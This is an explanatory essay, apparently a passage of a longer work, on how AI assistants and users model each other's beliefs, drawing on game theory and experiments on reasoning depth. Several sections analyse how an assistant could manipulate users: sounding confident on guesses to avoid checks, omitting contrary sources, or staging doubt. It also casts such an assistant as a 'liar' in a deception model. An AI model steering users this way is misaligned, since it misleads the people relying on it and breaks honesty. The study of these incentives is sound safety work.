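# Recursive modelling between AI and humans, and the incentive to manipulate

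## Beliefs about beliefs, and what counts as manipulation

Recursive modelling is reasoning about someone who is reasoning about you. A bluffing card player does it, and so does a job applicant who wonders how an interviewer will read a gap in a CV. It relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict or plan. An AI system that talks with people can do something similar by representing what its user believes about it and choosing its words partly for their effect on that belief.

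A user might ask an AI assistant factual questions and double-check an answer only when the assistant sounds unsure. If the assistant has seen enough of her behaviour, it can predict this. Many people behave roughly as she does. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual volunteers hard geography questions and the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. The volunteers relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured reliance phrase by phrase, and found that people relied on "I am certain it's" 96% of the time and never relied on "I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's".

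Checking only the hedged answers is a poor way to catch a language model's errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge, so this rule would have missed about three in four. Tone did carry a little information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These figures show that a model that chose its tone for effect could manipulate many people, though they don't show that any model does this.

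### The ladder of nested beliefs

At the lowest level, the assistant has no model of the user and hedges when its training disposes it to. At the next level, it has a model of her habits. It predicts that she will probably look a claim up if it hedges and probably won't if it states the claim flatly, but it attributes no mental states to her.

On the next rung the assistant represents why she behaves this way. She skips the check because she believes that the assistant sounds sure only when it has good grounds. Her belief belongs to the user's model of the AI, meaning whatever she believes about its goals, abilities, knowledge and likely behaviour. The assistant now has a second-order belief, a belief about a belief. (The word implies nothing about inner experience. The system carries certain information, and its outputs depend on that information.)

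An assistant can build such a model without asking the user. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 102 people steer an avatar past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the avatar. The participants knew which kind of robot they faced, and their paths gave noisy evidence of that knowledge. Similarly, a user who checks an answer elsewhere gives noisy evidence of how she views the assistant.

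Modelling a person's beliefs as well as her habits matters most when something changes. Suppose she catches the AI in a confident error. A model of her habits keeps predicting that she will accept confident statements until it has enough new cases. A model of her beliefs immediately predicts that she will trust a confident tone less, and perhaps also that a frank apology would win back some of the trust.

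She may also suspect that the assistant has noticed her rule. She then learns little from an unhedged statement, so she starts to check those too. An assistant that represents this suspicion has a belief about her belief about its belief about her, and it might add a few needless hedges to look candid. This nesting can in principle continue without limit. An agent's depth of reasoning is the number of nested steps it actually carries out.

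At the start of the example, the user assumes that the AI's actions are aimed only at the task and never at influencing her. Reasoning more deeply about the AI's intentions does not always help her, though. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that overestimated how deeply their partners reasoned. These agents mistook sincere behaviour for trickery and earned less as a result. A user who suspects a ploy in every plain sentence will check everything the assistant says, which removes the benefit of having one.

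### Three ways of counting the steps

Different fields number the levels of recursive reasoning differently. Behavioural economists use the level-k model, in which a level-0 player does not reason about others and each higher-level player responds to players one level below. Psychologists and logicians count orders of theory of mind. Some researchers, mostly in computational psychiatry and multi-agent AI, count depth of mentalising, which starts at −1.

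The table shows how the three correspond. For the first two, it follows *Theory of mind in the Mod game* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij), which roughly equates one step of iterated reasoning with zero-order theory of mind. The last column uses the formal definition from *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024).

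| What the assistant represents | Level-k | Order of theory of mind | Depth of mentalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0 | no clear counterpart | −1 |
| The user's habits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The user's beliefs about the AI | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The user's beliefs about the AI's beliefs about her | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The fit is loose, especially in the second row. A level-1 player assumes that the others follow some fixed, unstrategic pattern. The zero-order agent that de Weerd and colleagues describe learns the pattern from round to round, but it cannot form the belief that its opponents are trying to win. An agent at depth 0 of mentalising can form such a belief, because it infers the other party's preferences from that party's actions. Papers also use the same label differently. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a zero-order agent treats its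 partner as part of the environment, which puts it nearer the first row.

The third row is also ambiguous, because the order of reasoning depends on what the user believes. If she only expects hedged answers to be wrong more often, she has a belief about a pattern, and an assistant that represents this belief is reasoning at first order. If she believes the assistant knows when it is guessing, she is attributing a mental state to it. Representing that belief takes second-order theory of mind, which is how Brooks and Szafir classify it.

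Papers count orders of reasoning about beliefs differently, even for the well-known Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a ball somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and a child has to say where Sally will look. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) places this task at depth 0. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts in the world, with each further order modelling the one below, which makes the task first-order under that definition. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) counts the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so the task becomes second-order. A report that a model "reasons to the second order" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the orders were counted.

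An observer also cannot tell someone's level of reasoning from behaviour alone. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied 394 students playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. A student may defect throughout because she thinks the others choose at random (level 1) or because she expects everyone to defect (level 2). Gill and Rosokha could distinguish these cases only because they had also asked the students what they believed. Similarly, the assistant's statement "The treaty dates from 1847" looks the same whether or not the system has any model of the reader.

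### Best response, equilibrium and common knowledge

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what that player expects the others to do. Suppose the developers reward the assistant for every answer that the user accepts without checking. The assistant's best response to her rule is to sound sure every time.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Her rule and the assistant's constant confidence are not necessarily an equilibrium. Once the assistant stops hedging, her rule means she never checks. If errors harm her enough, she would do better to check some of its unhedged statements. In rock–paper–scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three options at random with equal probability.

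Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) points out that this assumption gives the players theory of mind of every order. Alon and colleagues object that common knowledge is rare in ordinary social life because people hold private information. Real reasoners stop at some order, and a user and an AI may well stop at different ones.

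### Ability, incentive and act

Steering means acting to change the user's model of the AI, whether towards the truth or away from it. It takes different evidence to show whether an AI can steer, whether it gains by steering, and whether it does steer.

In the example, changing the opening phrase raises reliance from zero to 96%. Any system that can write both phrases can cause this change, but doing so deliberately requires at least a model of her habits.

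The incentive depends on how the system is scored. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally defines an incentive for a behaviour as existing when the behaviour increases the system's reward in training. Its more formal definition uses a diagram of what the system decides, what those decisions affect and what training optimises. If a path runs from the decisions to the reward through some feature of the user, the system has an incentive to control that feature. In the example, the path runs from tone to her confidence in the assistant, then to her checking, and then to the score.

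Two scoring rules show how much the last link matters. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, and take the reliance rates of 96% for the confident phrase and zero for the hedge as given. If the assistant gets one point for each answer the user accepts unchecked, the confident phrase scores 0.96 on average and the hedge scores zero, whatever *p* is, so the assistant scores higher by sounding sure even when its answer is a wild guess.

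Now let the assistant earn one point when she ends up with the right answer, less a cost *c* for the trouble of a look-up, and assume that look-ups always succeed. The hedge earns 1 − *c*. The confident phrase earns 0.96*p* + 0.04(1 − *c*). The hedge wins exactly when *p* is below 1 − *c*, so if a look-up costs a tenth of a point, the assistant should sound unsure whenever it is less than 90% likely to be right. (This scoring is a step towards an assistance game, in which human and AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.)

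Both rules give the assistant a reason to influence what she believes about it. Only the first creates a manipulation incentive, meaning that the AI scores higher on its own objective by steering the user in a way that misleads or harms her. Under the second rule, the hedge may keep her from wrongly believing that this answer is safe to accept. The assistant could correct her more thoroughly by telling her that its tone is a weak guide and that she should check important dates however it phrases them. This would also steer her, using the same second-order belief. Brooks and Szafir list earlier work on both informative and deceptive influence: robots that plan their movements so that people can understand their goals, and one that used its model of a human competitor to fool that person.

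Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive to manipulate because it had too little data or training, or because it learned another strategy. Manipulation can also appear without such an incentive, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative people in its training text. Incentive also depends partly on ability, since a system that can barely influence people has little to gain by trying.

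*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's ability to manipulate people doesn't determine whether it does so. The study ran 13 language models through 1,000 four-turn conversations, with a private instruction setting each model's objective, and a judge scored every conversation for 15 manipulative strategies. The four models that averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150 were all among the five strongest on a public ranking of general ability. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, ranked second on ability but did not average above 30. This evidence is only suggestive, because another language model played the user, a language model did the main scoring, and general ability is only a proxy for the ability to steer people.

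### A working definition of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues sort existing notions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a definition, because each axis has its own difficulties. Under a strict working definition that requires all four, an AI manipulates a user when it influences her beliefs or choices in a way that serves its own objective, does so systematically rather than by accident and without her being aware of how, and leaves her misled or worse off.

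Carroll and colleagues define the intent axis in a way that can apply to a machine. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One approach they discuss suggests testing for intent by changing the effect of a behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose a user starts checking an assistant's confident answers and accepting its hedged ones without checking. If the assistant used to state its guesses confidently and now hedges them, its tone depended on what she checks rather than on how unsure it was.

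On one account, covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows and does not agree is being coerced. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see, with no requirement of harm. That seems too narrow in one respect, because a customer may know that a sales assistant's objective is to sell and still not notice how it is influencing her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes backfires, and covertness alone supports little more than that.

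Judging harm means comparing how someone fared with how they would have fared otherwise. The comparison is easy for the confident guess, because she would have looked it up if the same guess had been worded honestly. It is often harder, since people's views change anyway and observers disagree about which changes are bad. But dropping the harm axis would be worse, because nearly every AI system that deals with people influences them, and many are useful for exactly that reason.

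A true statement can also mislead by being selective. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. Similarly, an assistant could tell a user that three reference works support its date and omit a fourth, better one that disagrees. She doesn't check, and she is misled because she can't see that a source was left out. The definition counts this as manipulation if the assistant omitted the fourth source because of its effect on her. But every answer leaves something out, and an assistant that dropped the source for brevity would have produced the same sentence. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to vary the incentive or look inside the system.

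In the second hard case, an AI tutor knows that its pupil checks a step only when the tutor sounds unsure, and it uses this rule to help her. It knows a step is wrong but says, "I'm not sure about this line, could you look at it?" so that she will find the mistake herself. Her mathematics improves, and the tutor also gains if its developers score it on her learning. But the tutor plans this effect, conceals its method, and gives her a false belief about what it knows.

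Whether a tutor that sometimes pretends to be unsure is manipulating its pupil depends on her consent. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system that orders maths exercises is meant to change what pupils believe, and that people can meaningfully agree to such influence. If the pupil knows about the pretence and is happy with it, the method is no longer covert, even though she cannot tell which doubts are staged. If nobody told her, it counts as manipulation under the definition, though of a kind that most people would forgive. But once she finds out, she has less reason to check the next time the tutor says it is unsure, even though that doubt may be real.

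## How many steps people reason about one another

A pupil who wonders whether her tutor's doubts are staged reasons one step further than a pupil who takes them at face value. If most users never take that step, an AI can easily influence them by choosing its tone for effect, but this soon stops working if most users take that step and several more. Since the 1990s, experimental economists have estimated how many such steps people take, mostly by having them play simple games for money.

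### The guessing game in two models

In the guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The target can never exceed 66.7, so guessing higher is pointless. If everyone sees this, guessing above two-thirds of 66.7, which is 44.4, is also pointless, and the same argument then rules out everything above 29.6. Repeating the argument indefinitely leaves only zero, and everyone choosing zero is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

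Real players stop somewhere on the way down. In the level-k model, a level-0 player picks at random, so guesses at this level average 50. A level-1 player assumes that all the others are at level 0 and best-responds with two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that all the others are at level 1 and guesses two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. In general:

guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

The formula leaves out the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is small in a group of fifteen or more.

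It is odd that a level-2 player, who has just taken two steps herself, should believe that everyone else takes exactly one. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, dropped this assumption. In their model each player believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that the numbers of people at each level follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter τ (tau), the average number of steps. The share of people at level k is then:

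f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Under this formula, the group at level k is τ/k times the size of the group just below it. High levels are therefore rare, which fits the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory. A level-k player judges the relative sizes of the groups below her correctly, but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. She believes that the share of players at a lower level h is:

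g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

She then chooses the best response to that mixture. If τ is 1.5, the formula puts 22.3% of people at level 0 and 33.5% at level 1. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is in these two groups, so she rescales their shares to 40% and 60%. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Share of people if τ = 1.5 | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model if τ = 1.5 |
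|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (average) | 22% | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 25% | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 13% | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 5% | 22.8 |

Further down the table, level-k guesses approach zero, while guesses in the cognitive hierarchy model level off at about 22.3. Even a very deep reasoner in the cognitive hierarchy model expects many high guesses from people who reason fewer steps, so thinking beyond three or four steps hardly changes her guess.

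### What people guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), 67 people played the two-thirds game in four groups, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) in each of four rounds. The average first-round guess was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody chose zero. Almost half the guesses were close to 33.3 (the first step of reasoning) or 22.2 (the second), and no more than a tenth were at the third step or beyond.

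The players saw the results after each round, and their guesses fell. In one group the average dropped from 39.7 to 16.7 over the four rounds. When Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average, the most common choice in every round was two steps below that average. The share of guesses three steps below it rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth, but most of the fall came from players moving their starting point rather than reasoning more deeply. Similarly, a user who has caught an assistant in several confident errors might trust it less without thinking any harder about why it sounded so sure.

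Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 samples of people playing guessing games. The median estimate of τ, the average number of steps players take, was 1.30 and the mean was 1.61, but estimates varied widely between samples. They were 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55. Camerer and colleagues suggest using 1.5 for a new game, which is probably as good a guess as any for most groups. Individual players also differ a lot. When the average is 1.5, about a fifth of players take no steps and another fifth take three or more.

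### Games that separate the levels

A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reached it. A player can guess 22.2, as a level-2 player would, without ever thinking about what a level-1 player would do. She rules out every number above 66.7, assumes that the others choose evenly among the remaining numbers, and so expects an average of 33.3. Crawford (2008), in *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*, shows that in the standard game, for any k, a player who rules out bad guesses for k rounds and then assumes an even spread guesses the same number as a player at level k + 1.

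In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) designed 16 games to tell such rules apart. Each player had her own range of allowed guesses and her own target, a multiple of her partner's guess. In one game, the first player's range was 300 to 500 and her target was 0.7 times her partner's guess. The partner's range was 100 to 900 and his target was 1.5 times hers. At level 1, she expects him to pick at random, which averages 500, so she guesses 350. At level 2, she expects him to assume that she picks at random, which averages 400, and therefore to guess 600, so she guesses 420. At level 3 she guesses 367.5, and in equilibrium 500. Over the 16 games, each rule produces a different series of guesses.

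The 88 participants got no feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn. Forty-three of them matched one rule to within half a point in at least seven games. Twenty followed level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3, and eight the equilibrium. Each game allowed hundreds of possible guesses, so anyone is very unlikely to match a rule that often by luck. According to Crawford, no participant reasoned by ruling out bad guesses, and none best-responded to the way people in the experiment actually played. The other 45 participants fitted the rules less well, and the level-k model accounts for only about half of participants' departures from equilibrium.

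*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) tests whether people reason further when the steps are easier, using a game that needs almost no arithmetic. Two players each ask for a sum between 11 and 20 shekels and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The natural starting point is to ask for 20, so one step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18 and three to 17.

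Of 108 economics students who had not studied game theory, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The remaining 20% asked for 16 or less, but many of them later called their choices guesses, and only one student described a chain of four steps. Almost all who chose 17, 18 or 19 gave a step-by-step reason, though those who chose 17 did so less often. Arad and Rubinstein also tried a version that made 20 a more attractive starting point and another that removed the cost of going lower, and neither led to deeper reasoning. In this game people typically took two or three steps, about one more than in the guessing game. However, the level-k model has predicted choices badly in some close variants of this game.

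Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, found even deeper reasoning with a different method. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the choice of the next player along. The last player has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Kneeland then changed only the last player's payoffs, so that a different action became best. The player just before the last has a reason to respond to this change only if she expects the last player to be rational. The player before her must also expect her neighbour to expect this, and so on up the ring.

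Kneeland's participants played every position in the ring, and she inferred how many steps they reasoned from the position at which they stopped responding to changes in the last player's payoffs. She estimated that 93% were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also believed that others believed this, and 22% went at least one level further. Counting rationality alone as one step, about a quarter of people stopped at two steps and 44% went further. The ring makes the chain of reasoning easy to see, which probably helps people reason further. The method also assumes that people who don't reason as far as the last player will ignore a change in that player's payoffs. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a two-step limit on human ability.

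### Inability or doubt about others

A player of the guessing game may see that the argument leads to zero, but zero is a poor choice if she thinks the other players won't see it. It would have lost in Nagel's groups, where the target was about 24.5 and a guess of 22.2 came much closer. In the 11–20 game, the percentages imply that asking for 17 earned the most on average, about 23.0 shekels, against 22.4 for asking for 16, so a fourth step of reasoning would have earned a player less. Crawford adds that a capable player may also doubt whether others believe that she is capable.

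A shallow choice may come from a limit on the player's own reasoning or from a low opinion of everyone else's. The two-player version of the guessing game separates these explanations. With two players, the lower number always wins, so zero can never lose and doubts about the opponent no longer matter. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played two such games. Only 16 chose zero in at least one game, and only six chose it in both.

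When Barak and Costa-Gomes told the 72 students exactly what eight opponents had chosen, 59 picked the best reply, so most could do the arithmetic. But in one of the two-player games, only 17 made a choice that fitted their own predictions of what the other participants would do. This is a problem for both models, which assume that everyone above level 0 best-responds to their beliefs. It also suggests that many people stop reasoning early because they don't understand how the game works, rather than because they have thought about the other players and concluded that those players reason poorly.

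A choice that looks like the result of deep reasoning can also mislead. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter replicated the limited depth of reasoning that Arad and Rubinstein had found, and saw little learning when people played repeatedly. Under time pressure, however, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, in which half of all requests are for 15 or 16. Lindner and Sutter think that hurried players rely on intuition, feel less drawn to the highest sums, and land near the equilibrium perhaps by coincidence. If so, inferring the number of reasoning steps from the requests alone would make hurried people appear to reason more deeply than they do.

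*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) models both the limits of a person's own reasoning and her doubts about how far her opponent will reason. A player takes each further step only if it seems worth the effort. Higher stakes therefore lead to more steps, and a person who finds such reasoning easy goes further for the same reward. Her choice also depends on how far she expects her opponent to go. A player who can take four steps acts on two if she expects her opponent to take one, but she can't get beyond four even if she expects her opponent to take six. In an experiment, Alaoui and Penta varied both the payoffs and what participants knew about their opponents, and choices shifted in the directions the theory predicts.

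Other evidence on the stakes points the same way but is thin. In one comparison by Camerer and colleagues, the estimated number of steps roughly doubled or more when the payment rose from $1 to $4 per person per round. But the high-stakes group had only 14 members, and the confidence intervals overlap. The game also had an unusual equilibrium of 72, so even small movements towards it count as many steps. On opponents, Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

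People can also adjust to an opponent they know nothing about, if they get enough feedback. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 553 people playing many rounds of games like rock–paper–scissors. In these games, a level-0 player tends to repeat the move she has recently played most often. If that move is paper, a level-1 opponent plays scissors. A level-2 player anticipates the scissors and plays rock.

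In some of these experiments, participants played against a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time, without being told which level. They scored above chance against all three levels, but less well against the higher ones. About 78% worked out the right level for the opponents they faced. Buergi and colleagues estimate that 79% of the participants could reason as far as three steps.

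This is well above the estimates from one-off games, as expected, because a player who learns the result of every round can notice that an approach has stopped working and try another. With only three possible moves, the estimate may overstate how far people reason. The third step in rock–paper–scissors leads back to the opponent's own favourite move, so someone could discover by trial and error that copying wins, without reasoning that far. But Buergi and colleagues compared their model with several simpler learning rules, and theirs predicted the choices better, including in versions with four moves. Their finding suggests that many people who would take one or two steps against a stranger can take another after watching that opponent for a while.

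### People facing machines

If the depth of a player's reasoning depends on what she believes about her opponent, it should change when the opponent is a machine. Coricelli and Nagel, in *The neural basis of bounded rational behavior*, describe a 2009 brain-imaging study in which 20 people played the guessing game, sometimes against nine other people and sometimes against a computer that they knew chose the nine other numbers at random.

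Against the computer, everyone chose numbers close to level 1, which is the right reply to random numbers. Against people, seven participants moved to level 2 or higher, ten stayed near level 1 and three chose more or less at random. The computer condition alone would not have distinguished the seven deeper reasoners from the ten who stayed near level 1. When they faced people, the deeper reasoners also showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that is active when people think about other minds. How well participants anticipated the others' guesses did not correlate with how accurately they did the arithmetic.

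A label alone can produce some of this difference. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a 2008 review, describes experiments in which people believed they were playing either a person or a computer, although the play was identical. The same brain region was more active when they thought their partner was human. In the studies by Buergi and colleagues, participants could not tell programs from people by how they played, so people's beliefs about an opponent may come largely from what others tell them.

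In these older studies, participants believed that the computer chose at random or followed simple rules. A language model that answers fluently gives a very different impression. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player version of the two-thirds game for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the language models. The number of students who chose zero rose from three (4.2%) to eleven (15.3%).

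Most of the change came from students who switched to guessing zero. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, but 38% guessed higher. The order of the tasks may explain part of the drop, because everyone faced the models last and might have understood the game better by then. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the three-player game against people came first, the difference in averages shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. In the remaining sessions, students still guessed zero about three times as often against the models as against people, but that difference fell just short of significance.

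Of the eleven students who chose zero, six explained that the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero too, so that everyone would share the prize. This is a strange thing to expect in a contest, because sharing the prize does not make it bigger. Several of these four were among the students who had shown the best grasp of the game. Skill at strategic reasoning evidently did not stop them from expecting goodwill from a machine, though four people are too few to support a general claim about users.

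Both models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) chose 50, the level-0 guess. The students who chose zero had badly overestimated them but still won, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. The students learned the models' choices only at the end of the experiment, so they based their view of the models on reputation and had no chance to correct it during the game. Both models are now long out of date. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists later work in which language models guess closer to the equilibrium than people do, so the same expectation might be more accurate today.

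### Users who shape what a system learns

A user can also reason about what a system is learning from her. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and told its users different things about the algorithm that chose their songs. Users who were told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on how long they listened. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapted their behaviour to recommendation algorithms in daily life. Some ignored things they enjoyed so that the algorithm would not recommend too many similar things.

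A user who changes her habits because she knows a recommender predicts her from them is taking two steps of reasoning about nested beliefs. She only has to see that her clicks are evidence and that something will act on that evidence; she needn't think the algorithm has a mind. People who might manage only one step in an unfamiliar guessing game seem to do this quite easily, perhaps because they have used such systems for years and can see how the recommendations respond.

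Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found similar behaviour with money at stake. Their participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Some participants heard that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. They turned down unfair offers, losing money, to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would never face it themselves. They continued to do this in a later session, after hearing that their answers would no longer train anything.

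In both experiments, the participants knew that a system was learning from them and roughly what it was observing, which is probably why so many of them responded. Neither experiment tested whether people notice when a system is trying to influence them in return. This is harder to see, because although a user can tell something about what a recommender has learned from the next song it plays, she can't tell from an assistant's confident sentence whether it chose that tone because of how she would react.

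### How far a user is likely to go

None of these experiments measured how many steps people take with an AI assistant in ordinary use, but the levels also apply to the user who checks only hedged answers. Her rule is a level-1 response, because she treats the assistant's tone as a fixed habit. A trusting user, who assumes the AI acts only to do the task and never to influence her, stays at this level however clever she is. Suspecting that the assistant fits its tone to her rule takes a second step, and allowing for an assistant that expects this suspicion takes more than two.

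Most people can take the second step. About 71% of Kneeland's participants took it, as did most of those who faced a level-1 program in the experiments by Buergi and colleagues. Fewer took it in the guessing game, where one step was about as common as two. Estimates of how many people take a third step range from under a tenth in Nagel's first round to nearly half in the ring games, and rise to three-quarters or more when people could learn from feedback. An AI that assumed a depth of 1.5 for every user would be wrong about many of them, and the same user may well reason further about a large payment than about a pub quiz.

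The games also gave people a reason to think strategically that a chat does not. Participants knew they were in a contest, and in most cases they knew the other players wanted to win. A person who asks an assistant for the date of a treaty is not told that she is in a contest and may not see one. She is therefore likely to reason fewer steps than these experiments suggest, unless something makes her suspicious. Thinking the assistant is more intelligent does not necessarily make her suspicious. Someone who expects it to be both clever and cooperative, as a few of the students playing against ChatGPT and Claude apparently did, has no reason to check its confident answers more often.

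## How a deeper reasoner gains by misleading a shallower one

Standard game theory has trouble explaining how anyone gains from lying when both parties can say anything without penalty and their interests are opposed. Yet a user who treats an assistant's confident tone as a fixed habit seems easy to mislead for an assistant that reasons one step further than she does.

*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) points out that deception is common and often works, even between enemies. Yet consider a zero-sum game in which a sender announces what it is about to do and a receiver then responds. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the announcement is uninformative and fools nobody. If it carried any information, the receiver could use it to do better at the sender's expense. The sender therefore prefers to announce something uninformative, and a receiver who understands this ignores the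 announcement.

His main example is the D-Day landings of 1944. The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. It is odd that the Germans let an easily faked message from an enemy sway them. It is also odd that the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and take Calais, which was the better prize. (Crawford admits that the real history was much more complex.)

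### Liars, truth-tellers, believers and inverters

Crawford offered a model to explain both oddities in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001; journal version 2003). The Allies send a message, "Calais" or "Normandy", which has no direct effect on payoffs. Both sides then choose a location at the same time. The table shows the Allies' gain, which is also the Germans' loss. *a* is greater than 1 because an unopposed landing at Calais is worth more than one at Normandy.

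| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | *a* |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

In the standard equilibrium, both sides ignore the message and randomise. The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*), the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability, and the Allies gain *a*/(1 + *a*) on average. If *a* is 1.4, their average gain is 0.58.

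Crawford then lets some players reason only a fixed number of steps, as in the level-k model. Level-0 players here take words at face value, rather than choosing at random as they do in the guessing game. This is because people who hear a message, even from an enemy, tend to work out its literal meaning before they think about the motives behind it. Each sender chooses the best response to the receiver one level down, and each receiver chooses the best response to the sender at her own level.

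| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | says "Calais", attacks Calais | believes the message |
| 1 | says "Normandy", attacks Calais | inverts the message |
| 2 | says "Calais", attacks Calais | believes the message |
| 3 | says "Normandy", attacks Calais | inverts the message |

These senders all attack Calais and differ only in what they say. Crawford therefore groups them into truth-tellers and liars, and the receivers into believers and inverters. He also adds sophisticated senders and receivers, who know how common each type is and best-respond to the whole mix, including one another. No player can see the other's type.

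The trusting user from the earlier sections is a believer. An assistant that states a guess confidently because she will accept it corresponds to the level-1 liar.

### A worked case

Let *a* be 1.4. Among the receivers, 45% are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated. Among the senders, 60% are liars, 20% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated.

The sophisticated sender's best plan is the one the Allies used: say "Calais" and attack Normandy. Believers defend Calais because they trust the message, and sophisticated receivers defend it because most senders attack there whatever they say. The plan therefore beats 85% of receivers. Each win is worth 1, so the average payoff is 0.85.

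| Sender | Plan | Receivers it beats | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | says "Calais", attacks Calais | inverters | 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 |
| Liar | says "Normandy", attacks Calais | believers | 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 |
| Sophisticated | says "Calais", attacks Normandy | believers and sophisticated receivers | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |

This outcome is an equilibrium among the sophisticated players only under certain conditions. Believers must outnumber inverters, or the opposite message would fool more people. The smaller prize must also be worth more overall than the larger one. Attacking Normandy earns the combined share of believers and sophisticated receivers, which is 1 minus the share of inverters. Attacking Calais after saying "Normandy" earns *a* times the share of believers. The condition is therefore:

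*a* × believers + inverters < 1

Here the left side is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78, so the condition holds.

The sender population matters because a sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" could be facing a truth-teller or a sophisticated sender. If she defends Calais, she loses 1 to the sophisticated senders, who make up 20% of all senders. If she defends Normandy, she loses 1.4 to the truth-tellers, who also make up 20%. Defending Calais is better as long as:

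sophisticated senders < *a* × truth-tellers

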